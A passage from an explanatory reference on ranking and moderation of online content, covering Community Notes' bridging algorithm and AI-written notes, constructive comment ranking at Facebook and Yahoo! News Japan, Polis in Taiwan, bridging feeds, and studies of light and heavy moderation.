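A single political axis can miss other divides among raters. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that *μ* is 0.3, raters are equally lenient and there are no penalties. Half of each political camp trusts health agencies, and a note correcting a claim about vaccines gets 1.0 from everyone who trusts them and 0.0 from everyone who doesn't. Both camps then give the note an average of 0.5, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.20, too low for display. A note that every rater calls "somewhat helpful" also gets 0.5 from both camps and has the same intercept,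 so the model cannot distinguish it from the vaccine note, which half the raters strongly support.

To see how often X displays notes like the first, Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings and selected the 20% that divided raters least on politics. They sorted these notes into five groups by distance from the middle of the second axis. X had displayed 71.5% of the notes in the nearest group and 11.7% of those in the furthest. Without the minimum of 100 ratings, the rates were 45.8% and 2.7%, partly because notes far out on the second axis attract fewer ratings.

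Adding an axis would not be enough to get these notes displayed, because their intercepts are also low in the two-axis model and the current threshold would still exclude them. Some may also be less helpful. To display them, X would have to change the rule. Requiring agreement across both divides would display fewer notes than now, while accepting agreement across either one would display more, including notes that most supporters of one party reject.

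There is also stronger evidence that the axis exists than that it measures trust in institutions. The researchers had no survey of raters' trust, so they inferred the axis's meaning from the topics. A second dimension learned from eight other topics helped predict how the same people rated notes on COVID and Ukraine, so it reflects something lasting about raters, but it matched the "trust" axis only loosely. Differences between countries and languages also account for some of the second axis.

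### Helpful notes that fail in simulation

Truong and colleagues tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, setting each note's true helpfulness themselves, because nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve to appear. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The researchers then made ratings as sparse as they are on X, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, and the algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in most settings, even though every rater was honest.

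In the simulations, the result depended heavily on the raters' habits. When raters differed widely in leniency, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of helpful notes. It also withheld more helpful notes when people mostly rated notes from their own side. When they mostly rated notes from the other side, it withheld fewer helpful notes and displayed fewer unhelpful ones. X might therefore improve its results by steering raters towards notes they would not normally choose. The simulations also suggest that coordinated raters can sway which notes appear.

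In the simulation's most polarised setting, nearly 80% of the displayed notes were unhelpful by its standard. In the mildest setting, displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than they would have been without errors. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of real notes about COVID vaccines entirely accurate. That result is compatible with the 80% figure because an accurate note can still be irrelevant, and because the simulation counts a note that falls just short of the threshold as unhelpful. The finding about withheld notes is more worrying because it agrees with the real data on coverage.

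### Notes written by AI

Volunteers have become harder to keep. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, but only 44% of those who started in late 2024 were. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes as well. Human contributors still rate them, and the same formula determines which ones appear.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the US think tank R Street, counted 31,464 AI notes in the seven months to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes written in that period. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes also needed fewer volunteer ratings for each note displayed, 304 compared with 908 for human notes. The median time to a verdict was about six hours for both.

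By June 2026, a single system that X built and runs was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Miller and colleagues explain that the system estimates which posts are likely to earn a displayed note, drafts notes for them and discards weak drafts. It later deletes a proposed note if volunteers' early ratings suggest that the note will fail. X now displays 86% more notes per day than it did just before AI writers arrived.

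Li and Bakker (2026) provide a more independent test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political middle and on the left scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters tended to find the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%, against 18.0% of the human notes), probably because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

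AI writers may not do much for the most divisive posts. A system that learns from ratings can get better at finding words that both camps accept, but it can also learn to avoid posts on which they never agree, and X's system skips posts that seem unlikely to earn a note. R Street's figures are encouraging, since X displayed 15.8% of AI notes about politics compared with 5.7% of human ones, but the AI writers may have picked easier political posts. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority of false election claims it checked. The share was 93.1%, according to a summary on the page of The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

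Another concern is that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes, as DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. X presents the programme as one in which users, not the company, decide what appears. Volunteers can still reject any note, but the company now writes about half of the notes that readers see.

### Adoption by Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems, and Meta and TikTok use X's core algorithm. Meta launched its version in the United States in March 2025, as it ended its fact-checking partnerships there. By July, according to Truong and colleagues, about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published about 6%. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors.

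de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) analysed a year of X's data and warned Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, of a tension in the model. People across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes because the process is open and collaborative, but the same process makes the system slow and weak on polarising content.

The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta switched to Community Notes. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the notes reached posts by politicians, but that volunteers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers and did not always check facts. Outsiders can hardly measure how often Meta's notes come too late or fail for lack of agreement. When Truong and colleagues wrote in 2025, neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access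 to its data, so nearly everything known about this kind of system comes from X.

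## Other deployed systems: comment sections, civic consultations and optional feeds

Outside Community Notes, companies and governments have used constructive ranking to order comments, policy proposals and whole feeds. They mostly measured what was easy to count, such as clicks, visits and abuse reports, so these cases provide more evidence about what it takes to run such a ranker than about polarisation.

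### Facebook's comments and "bad for the world" posts

Facebook tested diverse approval as a way to rank comments, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023) reports that comments with positive reactions from a diverse audience were of higher quality, and that users were "much less likely" to report them for bullying, hate or inciting violence. The article gives no figures, and it is a supporter's account, since its co-author Aviv Ovadya proposed bridging-based ranking.

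The finding suggests that a platform can use patterns of approval to find comments that break fewer rules, without analysing the text. It doesn't show that people who saw those comments first wrote more politely or thought better of each other. Some of the comments may have been compliments on a recipe, which readers would be unlikely to report however they were ranked.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments that Facebook staff called "P(Bad for the World)". The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to answer "bad" for posts with large audiences. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Internally, Facebook summarized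 the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Suppose that of every 100 views, 10 go to very bad posts and 10 to mildly bad ones. Removing 80% of the views of very bad posts would prevent 8 views, while removing 20% of the views of both kinds would prevent only 4. Facebook's weaker version left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved it.

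A Facebook spokesman said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But internal documents show that Facebook set a similar condition on another proposed ranking change. Anna Stepanov, a Facebook employee, reported that Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but that the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or "Meaningful Social Interactions", was the measure of active engagement that Facebook had adopted in 2018.

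Politics may have been another obstacle. Facebook built software to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract a flood of hateful comments. It used the software only in groups, not on publishers' pages. Two people familiar with the decision told Roose and colleagues that policy staff had found wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, denied that politics was the reason. He said that the software could penalize publishers for their followers' comments, and that attackers could get a page demoted by spamming it with toxic comments. The same risk exists for any system that ranks posts by the reactions they receive.

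After the 2020 election, Facebook briefly gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers, which made CNN and NPR more visible and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had always meant it to be temporary.

### Constructive comments on Yahoo! News in Japan

Yahoo! News, one of Japan's largest news sites, has used a constructiveness score to rank readers' comments since 2018. A busy article can attract thousands of comments, but the article page shows only three, and readers have to click to see the rest.

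Yahoo counts a comment as constructive if it is relevant, is not abusive and does at least one of four things:

- tries to start a discussion
- makes an objective point, with evidence if it needs any
- offers a new idea, solution or insight
- describes an unusual personal experience

For *Dataset Creation for Ranking Constructive News Comments*, Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura (2019) paid online workers to apply this definition. Ten people judged each of 80,000 training comments, and a comment's score was the number who called it constructive. Forty people judged each of 42,436 test comments. The workers agreed only moderately, as one would expect when the definition depends on what each reader finds new.

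The workers' constructiveness scores had almost no correlation (−0.0036) with a measure based on likes and dislikes. In the test set, the comment that did best on likes and dislikes scored, on average, only 30% as high as the most constructive comment on the same article. A comment picked at random scored 26% as high, the longest comment 60%, and the best model's top choice 74%.

Length did so well because a long comment has more room to meet one of the conditions. This became a problem when Yahoo tried the ranking on its own site, as Tabuchi, Kobayashi and Murao (2019), in *Yahoo!ニュースにおける建設的コメント順位付けモデルの導入*, report. Editors liked the new lists but complained that they contained only long comments. The engineers therefore subtracted a fixed amount for each character:

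adjusted score = score − *α* × number of characters

If *α* is 0.01, a 300-character comment with a score of 5.0 drops to 2.0, while an 80-character comment with a score of 3.2 drops only to 2.4 and moves ahead.

Five editors then ranked lists produced by four methods, and Yahoo ran a two-week test on the live site. The table leaves out the fourth method, which simply excluded long comments and which the editors ranked second. The click figures are relative to the old ranking, which is set at 100.

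| Measure | Old ranking | Constructive | Constructive, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' average rank (1 is best) | 3.36 | 2.35 | 2.10 |
| Clicks to open the full list of comments | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Clicks to read the replies to a comment | 100 | 111.6 | 107.2 |

Yahoo adopted the adjusted version. Tabuchi and colleagues suggest that fewer people opened the full list because three substantial comments had satisfied them, and that constructive comments made people want to read the replies. Both explanations are plausible, but people also open replies to watch an argument. The paper does not give the number of users or a margin of error. Yahoo did not measure whether the replies were civil or whether readers' attitudes changed.

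It is also unclear what kind of ranking the new one outperformed. The 2019 paper describes the old ranking as a score based on predictions of abuse and similar problems. Kobayashi, Taguchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of In-House Competition for Ranking Constructive Comments*, repeat the figures from an earlier round of the editors' evaluation but describe the old ranking as based mainly on likes and dislikes.

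Yahoo later improved the model through a six-week contest among its employees. The organisers added almost 10,000 long comments to the training data, because earlier models tended to score comments higher just for being long. Three of the company's comment specialists compared the lists from five models and gave the winner an average rank of 3.11, against 3.86 for the earlier constructive model. Yahoo deployed the winner instead of a slightly more accurate combination of twelve models, which would have been too hard to maintain.

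Constructive ranking did not replace moderation at Yahoo! News. In 2020 the site received more than 330,000 comments a day and deleted about 20,000, or roughly 6%, according to Yahoo! JAPAN's *Yahoo!ニュース、不適切コメントへの対策として…* (2020). The following year it began to hide an article's comment section when software detected too many violations. This happened to 216 articles in the first two months, according to Yahoo! JAPAN's *Yahoo!ニュース、コメント欄非表示機能導入後の状況を公表* (2022). Yahoo might have deleted more comments without the ranking, but it published no comparison that would show whether this is so.

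Another problem was that the ranking scored each comment separately, so it could fill the top of the page with good comments that all made the same point. In 2023 the company added a model that groups comments by meaning and places a representative of each group near the top. Yahoo! JAPAN's *Yahoo!ニュース、コメント欄でより多様な意見が…* (2023) describes this as an attempt to weaken echo chambers, in which a repeated opinion comes to look like the majority view and attracts more extreme versions of itself. It gives no measurements of the effect.

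### Polis and the regulation of Uber in Taiwan

Polis, the consultation tool that rewards statements with support in every group of voters, has had a more visible effect on policy. Its best-known use is vTaiwan, a consultation process between citizens and government set up by volunteers from the Taiwanese civic technology network g0v. In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan held a consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber, whose arrival had caused a conflict with taxi drivers. About 3,000 people took part over four weeks, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The instructions for participants on the consultation's page, *UberX 自用車載客*, described the system as a search for opinions that different groups shared, not a head count.

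Participants gradually refined their statements to win more votes, and ended up with seven that almost everyone approved of. MIT Technology Review gives three of them:

- Regulation by the government should be fair.
- Owners of private cars that carry passengers should have to register them.
- Drivers should be free to work for more than one fleet or platform.

Taxi drivers and Uber drivers can both support the call for fair regulation without committing to much, because each group can decide what "fair" means. Polis tends to give such statements high scores. A vague statement that 95% of each of two groups accept scores about 0.90, while a specific compromise that 70% of each group accept scores 0.49. The other two statements are more useful because a regulator could write either into law.

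The results helped set the agenda for a public meeting that August. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, then took the proposals into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted new regulations along similar lines. Polis probably helped by showing the two camps where they agreed, but nobody ran a comparable consultation without it to test this. The talks may have mattered just as much, and so may vTaiwan's rule that the government agrees either to act on points of consensus or to explain, one by one, why it can't.

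The participants were not a random sample of the public. Organisers approached Uber drivers, taxi firms and policymakers, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, reports that vTaiwan recruits through ministries, activists, a mailing list and paid advertising, and may ask people to invite others they know. *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*, which is based on documents and interviews, found that most participants were familiar with the internet.

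Polis gives small groups of voters as much weight as large ones, but it can't correct for people who never vote. The views of a taxi driver who rarely goes online are missing from the result unless others who share them take part. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says that vTaiwan deliberately concentrated on issues with an online component. That choice suits vTaiwan's participants, but it makes the Uber case a weaker guide to how Polis would handle pensions or land use.

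Sorting people into groups can also exaggerate their differences. *Sorting a Public* examined the comments in a vTaiwan debate, the order in which they appeared and the pattern of votes. It found signs of more nuanced positions and more potential for dialogue than the division into opposed groups suggested. Polis uses only votes, so it can't distinguish between two people who reject a statement for opposite reasons.

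### X's pilot for ordinary posts

In 2025 X started to apply the idea behind Community Notes to ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* describes the design. X looked for posts whose first few likes came from people with different views. A prompt under those posts asked a small group of American Community Notes contributors to rate the post and give reasons, such as that it was funny or helped unify people on a polarising subject. X chose some of the contributors for their range of viewpoints, which it inferred from their past ratings, and the rest at random. It planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for identifying posts that people with different perspectives like.

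Because the prompt asks people directly, X doesn't have to guess what a missing like means. The prompt also collects reasons, which could help X separate a joke that everyone enjoys from an argument that wins over opponents. But X only asked about posts that had already attracted likes from both sides. A post seen only by the author's own followers would never reach the raters, even if it might have appealed to opponents.

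According to Social Media Today, X said at launch that the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree. It is unclear whether X ever did this, so the pilot is not evidence about a bridging feed. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, told Axios that the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues". X would need such agreement to be common for a bridging feed to have enough posts to promote.

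### Why controversial topics sink

*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, by Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, examines a simple bridging score using a dataset of 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The results suggest that if a platform ranked a whole feed by diverse approval, the top links could come from higher-quality sites, but the ranking could also push down links about controversial topics.

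This follows from comparing all links on one scale. The table uses invented scores for four links. The last column shows each link's score minus the average for its topic, which is 0.25 for abortion and 0.75 for gardening.

| Link | Diverse approval | Difference from topic average |
|---|---|---|
| A careful explanation of an abortion law | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| An attack on one side of the abortion debate | 0.10 | −0.15 |
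| A guide to growing tomatoes | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| A list of garden tools | 0.70 | −0.05 |

Under the plain score, a feed with room for two links shows only gardening. The explanation of the abortion law ranks below a list of tools, although it did far better than the other link on abortion. The adjusted score ranks the explanation first and the tomato link second, and still ranks the attack last.

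Milli, Thorburn and colleagues propose this kind of remedy in general terms, suggesting that bridging may need to account for topics if a platform wants to keep all of them represented. Instead of subtracting an average, a platform could reserve a share of the feed for each topic and use diverse approval to choose the links within it.

Either method requires someone to define the topics. If a platform grouped vaccines and exercise under "health", links about vaccines would rank low within that topic for the same reason that abortion ranked low in the example. Very narrow topics cause the opposite problem. If a topic consisted of two links to a conspiracy theory, with scores of 0.08 and 0.02, the first would be 0.03 above the topic's average. It would therefore rank above the list of garden tools, even though almost nobody outside one camp approves of it. A minimum score for every link would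 prevent this, but a minimum set too high would exclude controversial topics again.

The adjustment might also reduce the gain in quality. If part of that gain came from replacing politics with subjects that attract fewer unreliable sites, restoring politics would bring some of those sites back. A test on links that people had already shared also can't show how readers would react to the new order.

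### MySky and the people who choose it

MySky is a Bluesky feed that lets users set the balance between predicted engagement and constructiveness. It had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. The feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts by authors or on topics the user has engaged with before, and popular posts from elsewhere on Bluesky. Users can adjust these sources, and a "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature explains why a post appeared. The longer-term plan is to identify points of friction within a community and to consider who responds well to a post as well as what it says, which would bring MySky closer to diverse approval.

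MySky's user count shows that a constructive feed can attract people without a platform imposing it, but doesn't measure how often they open the feed or where they set the slider. Someone who moves the slider all the way towards engagement still counts as a user. MySky's supporters point to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested a similar score, but they have published no results on how MySky itself affects attitudes.

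Even a survey of MySky's users would be hard to interpret, because they chose the feed. Suppose people who pick MySky already rate their political opponents at 45 degrees on a feeling thermometer, while other Bluesky users rate them at 35. A survey would find a 10-degree difference even if the feed had no effect. Surveying the same users before and after they join would remove that difference, but people may try a calmer feed just after an angry election campaign, when their feelings would have softened anyway. Those who dislike the feed may also leave before the second survey.

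MySky could solve much of this by randomly giving some new users the constructive ranking immediately and others a few months later. The comparison would show how the feed affects people who want it, but not how it affects people who enjoy partisan fights and would never choose it.

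## What light and heavy moderation do

There would be less reason to build a constructive ranker if light moderation did little harm or heavy moderation made few mistakes. The evidence on light moderation comes from X and Meta, which have both loosened their moderation since 2022. For heavy moderation, it comes from bans, a German law and experiments that hid toxic posts.

### X after its change of owner

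Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and most of its staff soon left, including many who worked on safety. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) tracked English-language hate speech on the platform from the start of 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts that contained a slur from a fixed list, then kept those with a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.7 and little sexual content. They read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 to be clearly harmful.

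The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after the purchase, while activity in general rose by 8%, so hate speech grew by about 39% as a share of all posts (1.50 / 1.08). Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, compared with 4% for ordinary posts.

Musk's X had promised to leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people, a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". If that had worked, each hateful post should have received fewer likes. Instead, total likes on hateful posts rose 70% while the number of posts rose 50%, so likes per post rose about 13%. This figure is rough because the researchers included reposts when counting posts but not when counting likes. Still, it gives no sign that downranking made up for lighter removal in those months.

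The study cannot show that Musk's policies caused the increase, which began shortly before the purchase. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), the researcher Amalia Álvarez Benjumea points out that the study had no comparison group, and that particular events or a change in who used X could explain the growth. The lasting change was also smaller than the first reports suggested. Hickey and others had found in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) that hate speech among users who posted any of it quadrupled immediately after the purchase.

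Twitter's moderation was already patchy before the sale, so the comparison is between patchy moderation and even lighter moderation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined posts from shortly before the sale and found that Twitter had removed scams and adult content at higher rates than hate. A search for nine extremely violent phrases still turned up genuine examples.

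Participation changed too. According to *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025), which uses the American National Election Study, Democrats led by about 45 percentage points among posts on Twitter in 2020, but by 2024 the balance had tipped towards Republicans. Many Democrats still visited X but posted far less, so a platform can lose many of one side's voices without deleting their posts. Hostility could explain the drop, but so could dislike of Musk's politics. Some Republicans may also have felt freer to speak.

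Sites founded on minimal rules tend to contain more hate. In *What is Gab?*, Zannettou and colleagues (2018) found hate words in 5.4% of posts on Gab, a network that advertised itself as a home for free speech. That was 2.4 times the rate on Twitter. But Gab attracted people banned from other platforms, so the difference reflects who joined as well as what the rules allowed.

### Meta's cut in automatic removals

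In January 2025 Meta announced a new approach under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". It replaced its US fact-checkers with Community Notes and scaled back its automatic searches for violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment (ASIS International, 2026). *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (Ynetnews) reports that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Meta relied more on users to report abuse, but reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

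The change seems to have achieved its main aim. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Later that year it began to publish a global figure for precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Between the third quarter of 2025 and mid-2026, precision went from just over 90% to about 91% on Facebook and from 87% to about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

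Precision does not count the abuse that a platform misses. The table shows two invented policies on a platform with 1,000 abusive posts.

| Policy | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Abusive posts left up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 200 | 200 | 80% |
| Lenient | 400 | 40 | 600 | 91% |

The lenient policy cuts mistakes by 80% and raises precision, but leaves three times as much abuse online. Meta also judges correctness by its own rules, which it relaxed in January 2025, so a removal that was correct under the old rules could now count as a mistake.

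Meta estimates how much rule-breaking content it misses by measuring prevalence, the share of all views that go to such content. Most of the figures it publishes have stayed roughly constant. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported, and to 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026. Meta has variously attributed the increases to more sharing of such content, its own efforts to avoid mistakes, changes in how reviewers label samples, and world events. This category covers gory images more than hostile argument, so the rise is weak evidence of how people treated each other. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose, but Meta attributed the late 2025 increase largely to the labelling changes.

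The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger increase in Facebook comments directed at members of the House of Representatives. It analysed nearly 8 million comments directed at 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, from six months before the change to six months after, and reported that threats of violence had quadrupled. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The last two columns of the table adjust for this, using the group's figures as reported by Ynetnews.

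| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

As a share of comments, threats and hate rose by about two thirds, while bullying did not change. The raw number of threats matters more to a politician who receives them, but the share is a better guide for judging moderation, because part of the increase in comments came from a change in ranking. Meta stopped limiting political posts in people's feeds during the same period and began to recommend them more.

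The remaining increase could have causes other than lighter enforcement. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the same month, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Meta's decision from other reasons the comments became angrier. The language models classifying the comments were right about 79% of the time, which is low for detecting something as rare as a threat. Meta replied that its own figures showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be true, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook.

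Two smaller studies support the same conclusion, but only weakly. The Anti-Defamation League reported a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic comments to 30 Jewish members of Congress, according to The Jerusalem Post. Its data began on 1 January 2025, only days before Meta's announcement, so there was little earlier data for comparison. *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025), by the campaign group UltraViolet, describes a survey of 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people, and reports that the new rules led vulnerable users to censor themselves. Self-censorship is the harm most worth measuring on a lightly moderated platform, but a survey by opponents of the policy cannot establish how common it is.

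### Mistaken removals and whom they affect

Meta's figures also show that moderation still removed content by mistake after the company had relaxed it. In the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten was wrong, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That is a much lower error rate than that of the hypothetical filter in the first section of this reference, which made two mistakes for every correct removal. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted was removed by mistake, but users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. If they posted 200 billion, there could have been up to 200 million mistaken removals. Automation can also multiply errors suddenly. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

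An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Hickey and colleagues note that speakers of minority dialects, which classifiers often misread, report disproportionate censorship by platforms. Of the 100 posts they read that their own filter had caught, nine were harmless. These were typically posts condemning a slur, posts by members of a targeted group using a reclaimed word, or pornographic posts, often by trans sex workers. A platform that deleted everything the filter caught would have removed posts by some of the people it meant to protect. Meta does not break down its precision figures by group, so outsiders cannot tell whether its mistakes follow this pattern.

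### Bans and migration

Removing whole communities can reduce hate on the platform that bans them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites research showing that after Reddit banned several prominent hateful forums in 2015, users who stayed on the site posted less hate speech. Hickey and colleagues cite a similar result for Twitter, where followers of prominent offensive users posted less toxic content after the platform expelled those users.

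The people who leave may do more harm elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to independent websites their members set up after Reddit acted against them. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the users who moved from r/The_Donald.

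Such a move can reduce the number of toxic posts while increasing their share of the total. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day, 10% of them toxic, and its successor after a ban has 400, 15% of them toxic. Toxic posts fall from 100 to 60 a day and far fewer outsiders see them, but a larger share of what the remaining members read is toxic. Whether this is an improvement depends on which is the greater danger, recruitment or the radicalisation of those already involved. The study measured what people wrote online and did not track whether they became more or less violent.

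### Germany's NetzDG law

Germany tried to enforce heavier moderation by law. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Critics warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, since the law had no penalty for removing too much.

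The best evidence of a benefit comes from *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, which studies Germany's online hate speech law, NetzDG. It compares towns where the far-right party Alternative for Germany had many Facebook followers with towns where it had few. If online hate contributes to violence, the law should have reduced violence more in the towns with many followers. After the law came into force, posts about refugees became less hateful, and anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use.

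The effect is small, and the comparison is valid only if hate crime would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of town. But the study measures attacks on people, which almost no other study of moderation does. It does not settle the critics' objection, because a fall in hate crimes does not show how many lawful posts the platforms deleted. Someone who thinks they deleted many could accept the finding and still oppose the law.

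### An experiment that hid toxic posts

Bans and laws both remove content and punish authors, so studies of them cannot isolate the effect of seeing less toxicity on its own. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues isolated it with a browser extension in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). They recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text from 391 of them, while the other 351 served as the control group.

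The extension used Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and hid everything scoring above 0.3. A score of 0.3 roughly means three raters in ten would call a text toxic, so the filter was strict. It hid 6.6% of posts, comments and replies, and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The posts below moved up to fill the gaps. The platforms received no information about what the extension had hidden, and their rankers did not adapt.

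The table shows the change in daily use compared with the control group. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%)† | −0.4 minutes (1%) | −0.6 minutes (7%)† |
| Advertisements seen | −2.3 (27%)† | −0.6 (6%) | not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −0.6 (24%)† | −0.6 (13%)† | not measured |

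People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites and messaging services, where the extension hid nothing. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, or 0.13 standard deviations on each. The extension didn't hide or change their own posts, so this suggests that toxicity is contagious.

These results are less certain than the daggers indicate. When the researchers used a more cautious method that treats each person's days as related, the fall in overall engagement was significant only at the 10% level, though the result on contagion still held. The participants were also heavy desktop users who leaned Democratic.

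People may use a cleaner site less because toxic posts can make them curious, even about content they would rather not have seen. In a separate survey experiment by the same team, with 4,120 people, seeing more toxic posts made respondents 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts. Merely profane posts did not have this effect, and respondents found them more entertaining than clean ones.

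### Conflicting results on Nextdoor

Two much larger experiments found no such effects. Grüning and Katsaros studied 100,000 users in each trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who use their real names. The first trial, in 2022, hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them. Most people had already read them by then, so views fell by only 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid those with a toxicity score of 0.7 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial changed how often users visited or how many advertisements they saw, and neither reduced the number of offensive posts they wrote.

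On Nextdoor, only about one in 770 of the posts and comments that the second trial's control group viewed was offensive by the trial's standard, whereas the browser extension hid about one in 15. Removing nearly all offensive content where it is rare may change behaviour less than removing most of it where it is common. The results therefore suggest that a civil platform loses little attention by using a mild filter, and they do not refute the finding that Facebook loses attention under a strict one.

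Grüning and Katsaros instead favour the explanation that authors learn nothing when a platform hides their posts without telling them. They cite an earlier study of Facebook, in which authors broke the rules less after the platform removed their comments and notified them, while those whose comments it hid without notice did not change. Authors may therefore adapt to a ranking system only if they can see what it rewards.

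*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, also only partly supports the idea that toxicity is contagious. Participants shared less toxic content when they saw less of it, but mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. A smaller part of the drop came from participants becoming less willing to share a toxic post.

### An unexpected cost of hiding toxicity

Hiding toxicity may also harm the people it is meant to help. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the browser experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, this time measuring anxiety and depression with standard medical questionnaires. After six weeks, symptoms were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people for whom the extension hid toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The extension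 hid the same amount of content at random for another group, which showed no such effect, so seeing less content does not explain the result.

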